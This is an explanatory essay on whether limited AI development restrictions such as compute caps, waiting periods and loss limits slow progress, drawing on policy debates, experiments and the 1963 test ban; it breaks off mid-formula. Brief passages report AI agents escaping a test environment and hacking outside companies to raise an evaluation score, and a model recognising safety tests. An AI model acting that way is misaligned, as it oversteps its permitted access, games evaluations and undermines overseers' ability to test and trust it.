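# Whether limited restrictions on AI development achieve their aims

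## What a bounded intervention is and what it acts on

A bounded intervention in AI development is a restriction whose scope, size or duration is limited in advance. For example, a government might forbid companies to train any model with more than a set amount of computing power, or a company might promise to wait two weeks before using a new model to help build the next one. Export controls on AI chips are also bounded, as is removing one dangerous skill from a model while leaving its others intact. A general halt, in which everyone stops building more capable AI with no end date, is not bounded. Governments, companies and campaigners have proposed many limited measures, but people disagree about whether these slow AI development meaningfully or mainly serve to show concern. The answer depends largely on how developers build AI models and which input to that process each measure affects.

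### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Building one costs billions of dollars. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a survey of the industry in mid-2026, counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much, with OpenAI and Anthropic leading.

Developing a model begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, which tries at each point to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Researchers measure progress by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came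 next, calculated on text it has not trained on. A lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

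Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

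Using a trained model is called inference, and it requires chips, as training does. Customers pay for most of their use, while the developer's staff use the same model, or a stronger unreleased one, internally. Most proposed restrictions would not limit customers' use. 80,000 Hours, a group that publishes research and podcasts on AI risk, points out that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, everyone could still use ChatGPT as before.

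### What drives progress

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on models, is the easiest input to count, in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts. Algorithms also matter, because a better training method gets more capability out of the same chips. 80,000 Hours compares a limit on compute to a limit on a car's fuel, which holds the car back only until engineers build a more efficient engine.

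Researchers combine the two inputs in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later its researchers have found methods that reach the same capability with a third of the operations, so algorithmic efficiency has risen from 1 to 3. A new run of 10^25 operations now has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25, measured by the first year's methods. If the developer has also doubled its chips and uses them all, the figure is 6 × 10^25. A law that held every run to 10^25 operations would take away the doubling and leave the tripling. (The numbers are invented; how fast efficiency really rises is a contested matter.)

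Data is another input. Pretraining drew on the vast amount of text already in digital form, and reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers a grader can check. Researchers choose experiments and find better methods.

AI models now do a growing part of that research themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the first figures. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents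 ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute that went to AI research and development.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, went into Anthropic to estimate how this affects the speed of progress. Its central finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI research labour probably explains most of the increase (discussed by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the estimate.

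The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. This possibility matters for every bounded measure because a developer that loses one input can rely more on the others, and AI labour is the fastest-growing input.

### How researchers score capability

To say that a measure delayed or weakened AI, one needs a scale of capability that lasts. Single tests don't: models reach the top of a typical benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Many models have taken several of the same tests, so a statistical model can work out from the overlaps how hard each test is and how capable each model is. For each benchmark the expected score follows an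 S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark with D = 150 and s = 0.2, a model with C = 140 should score about 12%, one with C = 150 should score 50%, and one with C = 160 should score about 88%.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, which METR measures separately. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has climbed almost twice as fast since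 April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the turn to reinforcement learning.

The index has weaknesses that matter for regulation. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and a model that excels in one narrow field may get a low overall score. A model specialized in hacking could therefore score well below a general limit. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index with many private benchmarks, and hugobowne warns in *Epoch AI* that scores from that version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

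Pachocki would rather build limits on pretraining loss, which can't saturate in the way a benchmark does. Kaplan's reply of December 2026 shows the trouble with that. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures, with capability on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
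| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning raised o3 about 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi judges that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from stages after pretraining, though pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again. Pachocki concedes that loss does not capture such gains and proposes using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan prefers to combine benchmark scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research.

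### The four choices that define a measure

The drafters of a bounded intervention have to decide what it restricts, by how much, for how long, and who is bound. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a finer scheme in *How to pace the US frontier*, which covers, among other things, what a proposal targets, on whose authority it rests and who audits it. The last two questions belong with "who is bound", because only those willing to comply will follow a rule that nobody can check.

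The proposals below show how much the four choices can vary. The description of the waiting periods comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical blog Tech Trenches. The compute floors and the older-model rule come from the AI Futures Project, and the loss limit comes from Pachocki.

| Measure | What it restricts | By how much | For how long | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make future models more capable | All such use; safety, security and alignment work exempt | 14 days per model | Anthropic, by its own choice |
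| Proposed legal waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to build the next one | All such use | 60 to 90 days per model | Every frontier developer under US law |
| Compute floors | The share of compute left for capability research | At least 70% to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, so at most 5% remains | Open-ended; regulators adjust the shares | US frontier companies |
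| Older-model rule | Which AI models may help with AI research | Only models that finished training about nine months earlier or more | Open-ended | US frontier companies |
| Loss limit | Pretraining | No model beyond an agreed loss | Until developers reach a set milestone in monitoring AI | Developers that agree to it |

The two waiting periods restrict nearly the same act, but one applies to a single company for two weeks and the other to a whole industry for two or three months. Evidence about whether one works is therefore of little use in judging the other.

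Defining the restricted act is often the hard part. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have the same difficulty, because much research serves both safety and capability. It proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions, so that any capability work hidden there would help a company's rivals as much as the company itself.

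A restriction can last until a set date or until a condition is met. 80,000 Hours contrasts checkpoints with speed limits. Under a checkpoint, companies build freely until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as great skill at hacking, and must prove they can control it before going further. This has the advantage that the delay lasts as long as the problem does. But by then the model exists and somebody could steal it, and the proof rests on safety tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. OpenAI's model Astra could identify them around half the time. A speed limit slows everyone from the start and needs no such proof, but it also delays harmless work.

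### Halts and reporting thresholds

A bounded intervention can come close to a general halt. The AI Futures Project's simplest option would require US companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would stop their frontier training. It is still a bounded intervention only because it applies to one country's companies and its designers intend it as a stopgap until gentler rules are ready.

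Readers also confuse caps with reporting thresholds, partly because both are expressed as numbers of operations. A training-run cap at 10^26 operations would make larger runs illegal, while a reporting threshold at 10^26 leaves them legal but gives their developers duties, such as publishing a safety plan or testing the model. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, uses 10^26 as a reporting threshold. In *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, IT之家 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. Missing strong models is a flaw in a disclosure law, but lowering the threshold tenfold would still not ban any training runs.

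A duty becomes a restriction when developers who fail to meet it must stop the work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. This would be a checkpoint, which is a kind of bounded intervention.

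### "Pacing the frontier"

The debate has used this phrase since July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

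The letter asks for less than its title suggests. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi credits this distinction with winning so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction, objected that the letter downplays the danger.

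Others have since defined the phrase in more detail, but they disagree about what it means. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction, and counts a temporary pause as one way to do this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an agreement with authoritarian governments. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legal speed limits. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.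 Someone who declares support for "pacing" has therefore not yet made any of the four choices.

### What the measures are for

The stated aims fall into a few groups. Many measures are meant to delay a capability milestone. The AI Futures Project cares most about the period after what it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Other measures are meant to keep one dangerous ability out of use, such as help with building a biological weapon, without restricting progress elsewhere. Chip export controls are meant to preserve a lead over a rival. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports these controls alongside pacing and protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of American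 models.

Advocates of pacing most often say its aim is to gain time for safety work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talks about giving society time to harden itself against new capabilities, which is a different use of the extra time.

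A measure can serve one of these aims and fail another. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. On this view, a pause could have delayed every later milestone with almost no benefit to safety. A slowdown that binds only American companies may give researchers useful time but use up the companies' lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The group adds that slowing down could even enlarge the lead if the companies used the time to secure their models against theft.

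## What counts as success, and what makes a measure symbolic

Nobody can say whether a measure worked without first naming its aim. A bounded intervention succeeds if it causes a counterfactual delay at a named capability milestone, or the lasting loss of a named ability, and if that delay or loss is large enough for the aim its authors state. The delay is a difference between two dates:

counterfactual delay = date of the milestone with the measure − date of the milestone without it

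Suppose a law prevents a company from fully automating its AI research until March 2030. The law has caused a nine-month delay if the company would otherwise have done this in June 2029, but no delay if a chip shortage would have held it back until March 2030 anyway.

Only one of the two dates can be observed, so the other has to be estimated. These estimates are too imprecise for anyone to detect a delay of a few weeks by comparing dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for example, differ by about three years on when Automated Coder will arrive. The evidence has to come from working out what compute or methods a measure took away and how fast the developer could replace them.

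How large an effect a restriction must have to succeed depends on its aim. A three-month delay is plenty for a team that needs two months to finish a monitoring tool, but far too short for a legislature that wants two years to write rules. Removing an ability from a model has no lasting effect if anyone with a modest budget can restore it in an afternoon.

A symbolic measure expresses concern but does little to achieve its stated aim. The term describes a measure's results, whatever its author's motives, so even a sincere legislator can write a symbolic law. Symbolism can be useful, because a campaigner who warns of catastrophe is more believable if they also ask for a pause. But a restriction on AI development burdens other people, and there are less burdensome ways to send a signal.

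### Compliance, binding, effect and success

Perfect compliance is weak evidence that a rule works. Developers comply when they do what the rule demands. The rule binds when at least one of them would otherwise have acted differently. It has an effect when that change alters what AI can do, or when. It achieves its aim when the effect is as large as the authors needed. Four invented cases come apart at different points:

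| Case | Do developers comply? | Does it bind anyone? | Does it have an effect? | Does it achieve its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap set above every planned training run | Yes | No | No | No |
| A cap that binds, but better methods make up for it | Yes | Yes | Perhaps a shorter delay than it seems | Only if that delay is long enough |
| A one-week delay in which engineers close a security hole | Yes | Yes | A week's delay and a safer model | Yes, if the aim was to close the hole |
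| A measure that delays nothing but creates a working inspectorate | Yes | Hardly | None on AI so far | Yes for preparation, no for delay |

A cap of 10^27 operations is symbolic when the largest planned training run needs 5 × 10^26, because every developer obeys it without changing its plans. But if the largest runs were growing threefold a year, they would reach the cap in under eight months, and it would then begin to constrain developers.

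A cap on compute can delay a milestone even if better methods eventually make up for it. Suppose a milestone takes 4 × 10^26 operations with today's methods and a law allows only 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the developer will reach the milestone within the cap after about 15 months. The cap would be responsible for that delay, because efficiency would have tripled without it too, and the developer could have done the larger run as well. The cap fails only to the extent that it makes researchers find better methods sooner than they otherwise would have. If it led them to raise efficiency sixfold a year instead, the delay would shrink to about nine months. If they already had a fourfold improvement ready to use, there would be no delay.

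In the case of the one-week delay, the milestone is the first use of a new model, which thieves could have copied through the security hole. A week hardly affects the overall pace of AI, but it was long enough to close the hole before the model was used, so the measure succeeded unless the engineers would have closed the hole that week anyway. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large training run by six weeks raises the same doubt on a larger scale. Whether the engineers could have closed the hole without delaying the model is a question of necessity, which is a separate test.

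The inspectorate is the hardest case for the definition. If its founders promised a delay, they have failed so far. Yet the measure is not symbolic, because a government that already has trained inspectors is closer to an effective restriction than one that has none. Its value can be put as an expectation:

expected delay = chance that a government later imposes a cap × extra delay the cap causes because inspectors exist

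Suppose developers would evade a cap if there were no inspectors, but would be delayed by a year if there were. If the chance of a later cap is 30%, having the inspectorate adds about 3.6 months of expected delay, and if the chance is 2%, it adds about a week. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the inspectorate is symbolic or useful groundwork only because they disagree about how likely a later cap is.

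### The success condition in war and self-defence

Even a restriction that fails imposes burdens, and philosophers have long argued about whether anyone may do harm for a good cause that will probably fail. In the just war tradition, a state may go to war only if it has a just cause and a reasonable prospect of success, among other conditions. Some philosophers apply a similar success condition to individuals who defend themselves.

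Daniel Statman examined the success condition in 2008. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth 2022) quotes his explanation that when a war fails, people suffer terribly "with little or no redeeming compensation". An objective version of the condition requires the defence to actually succeed, while a subjective version requires only that the defender have reason to believe it will.

Either version seems to forbid hopeless resistance that most people consider justified. In April 1943 Jews in the Warsaw ghetto took up arms against their deportation to the Treblinka death camp, knowing they were almost certain to die. Since they could not save their lives, the condition implies that self-defence did not justify killing the Germans. Statman finds this shocking. Helen Frowe gives the example of a woman who cannot stop a rapist but can break his wrist, which she is surely permitted to do.

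Under Statman's "honor solution", whether an act succeeds depends on its goal, and the ghetto fighters' goal was to defend their honour. Resistance always achieves this goal, even when it changes nothing else, because it shows the aggressor and everyone else that the victim is more than an object.

Joseph Bowen, whom Hereth also quotes, points out that the solution requires harming the attacker to be the only way, or the most effective way, to affirm one's honour, so the harm is unnecessary if a milder act would do. Hereth argues that the theory is insulting to victims who do not fight back if it implies that they lose their honour, but that if they keep it, they did not need to harm anyone to protect it. Statman rejects this criticism in *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense* and maintains that victims who resist do partly defend themselves. Other philosophers avoid the puzzle by defining self-defence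 as resistance, which can make an attack harder without stopping it.

Some theories accept that pointless harm is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who has swallowed a lethal dose of poison and can do nothing about it. On one view, the poisoner keeps the right not to be harmed because harming him would avert nothing. A rival view holds that he lost that right by poisoning the victim, regardless of whether harming him would help.

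Suzanne Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, argues that war requires a reasonable prospect of success but that individuals may defend themselves even when the odds are poor. She traces the difference to the nature of political authority. But she does not allow individuals to use force purely as a gesture. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes her view that a person who does not believe force can fend off the threat "to some extent" cannot call using it self-defence.

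Gerald Lang's *Against the Odds* applies the condition to Ukraine, which had a just cause and a legal right to resist when Russian troops crossed its border in February 2022. His shorter essay of the same title, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2024, addresses the objection that the condition favours the strong, because an aggressor could make resistance wrong merely by growing powerful enough. Lang replies that war is not a boxing match, and that a government owes its soldiers some prospect that the fighting will achieve something because it commands them to fight.

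Like wars, caps on training runs burden people who threatened nobody and may not have agreed to them, such as a patient who gets a new drug later than she might have. Legislators who impose a cap owe those people a reasonable prospect that it will succeed. The prospect can be reasonable without being likely, since a one-in-ten chance of a year's delay could be worth a lot if the danger is grave. Weighing that chance against the burdens is a question of proportionality.

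The honour solution fits AI restrictions poorly because a person who resists hopelessly harms the attacker, while a government that passes a futile restriction to show its resolve mostly harms other people. Bowen's objection is also stronger here, because a government can express concern in a resolution while burdening almost no one. And if expressing concern counted as success, no measure could fail.

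The worry about favouring the strong does apply to AI regulation. If regulators may restrict only what they can expect to slow down, a developer gains by making itself hard to slow, for instance by moving its data centres abroad. But regulators, unlike soldiers in a hopeless battle, can respond by starting with a weak rule and strengthening it later.

### The first-step argument and its critics

Defenders of weak measures often rely on that possibility. Set out in full, their argument needs five premises:

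1. A restriction strong enough to achieve the aim cannot pass now.
2. A weak measure can pass now, at little cost.
3. Passing it improves the prospects of a strong one, because officials learn the work, lawyers settle definitions and companies get used to inspection.
4. It does not reduce demand for the strong measure by enough to cancel that improvement.
5. The strong measure will arrive before the milestone it is meant to delay.

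If all five hold, the weak measure is worth having even though it delays nothing itself.

The premise about better prospects is plausible when a measure builds something, as the inspectorate does. It is much less plausible for a cap set above every planned training run, because nobody gets practice enforcing it. The premise about timing is hard to satisfy in AI, because forecasters expect important milestones within a few years. A sequence of laws that took decades in another field would come too late.

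Critics concentrate on the fourth premise. They argue that the public has limited attention and limited patience with burdens. When a government adopts an easy measure, people overestimate its effect and conclude that the problem is being dealt with. They then lose interest in the more demanding measure that would have worked, and politicians who disliked it have an excuse to drop it. In that case the weak measure is worse than symbolic, because it has made the aim harder to achieve. *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, similarly argues that encouraging individuals to change their behaviour can distract the public from taxes and mandates, although the two approaches are compatible in principle.

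### Does a mild measure lower support for a strong one?

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the fourth premise in climate policy with six experiments, published in 2019. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the work began when Hagmann and Ho read a commentary on the question and were puzzled that nobody had evidence.

The strong measure was a carbon tax, set at $40 per ton when the experiments began. The weak one was a "nudge", a policy that steers people without forbidding anything. Under this nudge, electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the first experiment, half of them could adopt the tax or do nothing, while the other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group but 55% in the second, even though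 the second group could choose both policies.

Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the kind of nudge and the order of the decisions:

| Participants | What varied | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Green nudge available or not | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | The same again | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online | The same, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
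| 402 online | Green nudge, costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online | Retirement-savings nudge, costs spelled out | 44% | 44% |
| 409 online | Order of the two decisions | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Order of the two decisions | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online | Order of the two decisions | 70% | 60% |

The nine-point fall, the eight-point fall and the final ten-point fall are too small to be convincing on their own, but the pattern across the experiments is convincing. The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86%. In pensions policy, an automatic savings plan also lowered online participants' support for expanding social security, from 59% to 41%. Expertise did little to prevent the effect,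 which appeared among the graduates even though more than half of them had held jobs that involved public policy.

Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, telling participants how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax from 60% to 72%, with no significant loss of support for the nudge. Telling them that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well.

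Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. They showed people in Iran and Australia lists of climate measures that were either mostly lifestyle changes or mostly government policies. Participants then supported government action about equally whichever list they had seen. A further experiment with 624 Australians, in which each list contained only lifestyle changes or only government policies, again found no loss of support.

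*Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans about a $50 carbon tax. Some respondents first checked off the ways they already saved energy. The checklist lowered support only when the tax was described as costing individuals around $60 a month and respondents had not connected their habits to their values. Those who wrote a sentence or two about that connection became more supportive.

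*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews such work and concludes that the loss of support is often small and that campaigners can avoid it. It recommends that they choose actions with a large impact, be honest about how far the actions go, show how they resemble the policy they are meant to accompany, and present them as steps toward a larger goal.

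The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. Ghasemi and colleagues showed people lists and later asked for their opinions, whereas Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein offered decision-makers a cheap remedy and a costly one for the same problem. A legislature choosing between a reporting law and a cap on training runs faces a similar choice, so the second study deserves more weight there. But its participants made hypothetical choices and had no lobbyists or voters to face, and none of these experiments concerned AI. They support the limited conclusion that false reassurance is a real risk when a weak measure competes directly with a strong one, and that supporters can reduce this risk by stating plainly how little the weak measure does.

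### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Nuclear testing is a case that ran for decades. By the early 1960s American and Soviet tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world, but the two governments could not agree to ban all testing because they disagreed about inspections. Seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

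In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that needed no inspectors. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests stayed legal as long as the debris did not cross a border.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded as a measure against fallout. It restricted something its signatories were actually doing, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested heavily above ground in the two years before. Neither they nor Britain tested in the atmosphere again. Radioactive carbon in the air, which testing had nearly doubled in the northern hemisphere, began to fall. France and China refused to sign and went on testing above ground until 1974 and 1980, though on a much smaller scale.

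The treaty's preamble also named a larger aim, an end to all nuclear test explosions, but the treaty did little to achieve this for a generation. The United States carried out more than 600 further tests, about two-thirds of all its tests ever, and the Soviet Union carried out nearly 500. Underground testing was enough to develop new warheads, including ones small enough for several to fit on a single missile. The shift to underground testing was part of the bargain, as President Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of such tests to win over the Senate.

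Kennedy presented the treaty as a first step, and others did follow. Governments agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, a limit on the size of underground tests in 1974 and a ban on all tests in 1996, which has never entered into force. So the weak measure did not prevent stronger ones. But the full ban came 33 years after the first treaty, and mass protest against testing faded once the fallout had gone. It is hard to say how much of that decline was due to false reassurance, because the Vietnam War also drew activists away. The timing is discouraging for AI, because a first step that takes three decades to lead to a full ban fails the fifth premise.

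### The employees' letter of July 2026

The negotiators of 1963 settled for a partial nuclear test ban largely because they could not verify a full one. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks only for the means to slow AI development later, in an attempt to avoid being limited in the same way. It states that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist (full text reprinted by thezvi).

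The signatories say they are turning to the government because of competition. A company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals, which Axios likens to the prisoner's dilemma. The experts who spoke to Nolan say the companies therefore want neutral, government-backed rules, with checks that everyone is really slowing down at the same time.

The signatures are poor evidence of support for a slowdown. According to a count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed by the evening of July 28, though many senior people were among them. The signatories also want different things, and they can all sign because the request is for an option that nobody is committed to using. At OpenAI, Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but considers it negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao thinks companies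 must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, and Micah Carroll can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban.

The letter never aimed to make companies slow down, so the fact that none did does not make it symbolic. It should be judged by whether governments have working tools when they want them. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, list such tools as information about how far companies have automated their research, officials who can interpret it, and technology to verify agreements. They call these preparations "low-regret", meaning that little would be lost if the risk turned out to be small. They also worry that an unprepared government would act rashly under public pressure, and give the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Their argument differs from the usual first-step argument because they value preparation partly as a way to prevent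 a strong measure that would do more harm than good.

One of their goals, extending the American lead in AI to give the government more time to manage the risks, fits poorly with the rest. A reader objects that this could mean speeding up the research they may later want to slow.

Nate Soares objects that the letter's wording is falsely reassuring. He argues that mentioning "security measures" and "oversight" makes readers feel that ordinary techniques can handle the problem, when he expects them to be useless once AI systems improve themselves in earnest. He would have asked for the "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi prefers Soares's sentence but thinks many fewer people would have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. The letter follows Raimi's guidelines well in being framed as a step toward something larger, but less well in being candid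 about how far that step goes, since it doesn't indicate how strong a slowdown the tools would have to support.

A commenter on thezvi's post doubts that a letter seeking an international effort will achieve much, because the US government is unwilling to give international bodies control over a technology with military uses. The commenter adds that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little political influence, even though they had built the weapons.

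The letter did not end every demand for further action. On September 4, less than six weeks later, state lawmakers called on the companies, in a letter published on the New York State Assembly's site, to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing immediately and to keep working together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capability. The first-step argument predicts this order of events, but these legislators were already among the strongest supporters of AI regulation in the country and might have made the same demands without the earlier letter.

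## Caps on the size of a training run

A training-run cap is simple to write into law because it is a single number that developers can compare with their plans before a run starts. The EU AI Act already uses such a number to place extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The usual objection to a cap is that researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap limits capability less every year.

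### The erosion argument

The objection rests on four premises:

1. A model's capability depends on the effective compute of its training run.
2. The cap limits physical compute and leaves algorithmic efficiency free to rise.
3. Researchers go on raising efficiency at a steady rate while the cap is in force.
4. Efficiency has no ceiling low enough to stop them first.

It follows that developers will eventually reach any given capability milestone with a run that the law allows. The time this takes depends on the gap, meaning how many times more operations the milestone needs today than the cap permits. After t years, efficiency has risen by the yearly gain raised to the power t, and the milestone comes within reach when that figure equals the gap. Taking logarithms gives:

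t = ln(gap) / ln(yearly gain)

Suppose a milestone needs 100 times as many operations as the cap permits. Developers will reach it within the cap after about 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, or about 2.6 years if it rises sixfold every year. Lowering the cap tenfold would add only 2.1 years in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

The counterfactual delay is shorter than this, because developers would have needed some time to reach the milestone without a cap. Ansari puts the growth of training compute for frontier systems at a doubling about every six months, or fourfold a year. Suppose the cap equals today's largest run, and runs would otherwise have kept growing at that rate. With efficiency tripling as well, developers would have closed the hundredfold gap in about 1.9 years, so the cap delays the milestone by about 2.3 years. The same calculation for other rates gives:

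| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close a hundredfold gap under the cap | Delay the cap causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 8.8 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 9-fold | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |

Even at sixfold gains, the cap would therefore provide roughly the extra year that Amodei wants for safety work.

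This calculation's weak point is its assumption that training runs would have kept growing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept making each generation about 100 times larger, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A cap at the present size would not delay a developer that doesn't want to do larger runs.

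### How fast efficiency rises

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. Ho's team collected more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests from language models of 2012 to 2023, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of extra compute from that of newer methods. The compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. But large runs and new methods tended to arrive together, which made their effects hard to separate.

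Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this problem. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

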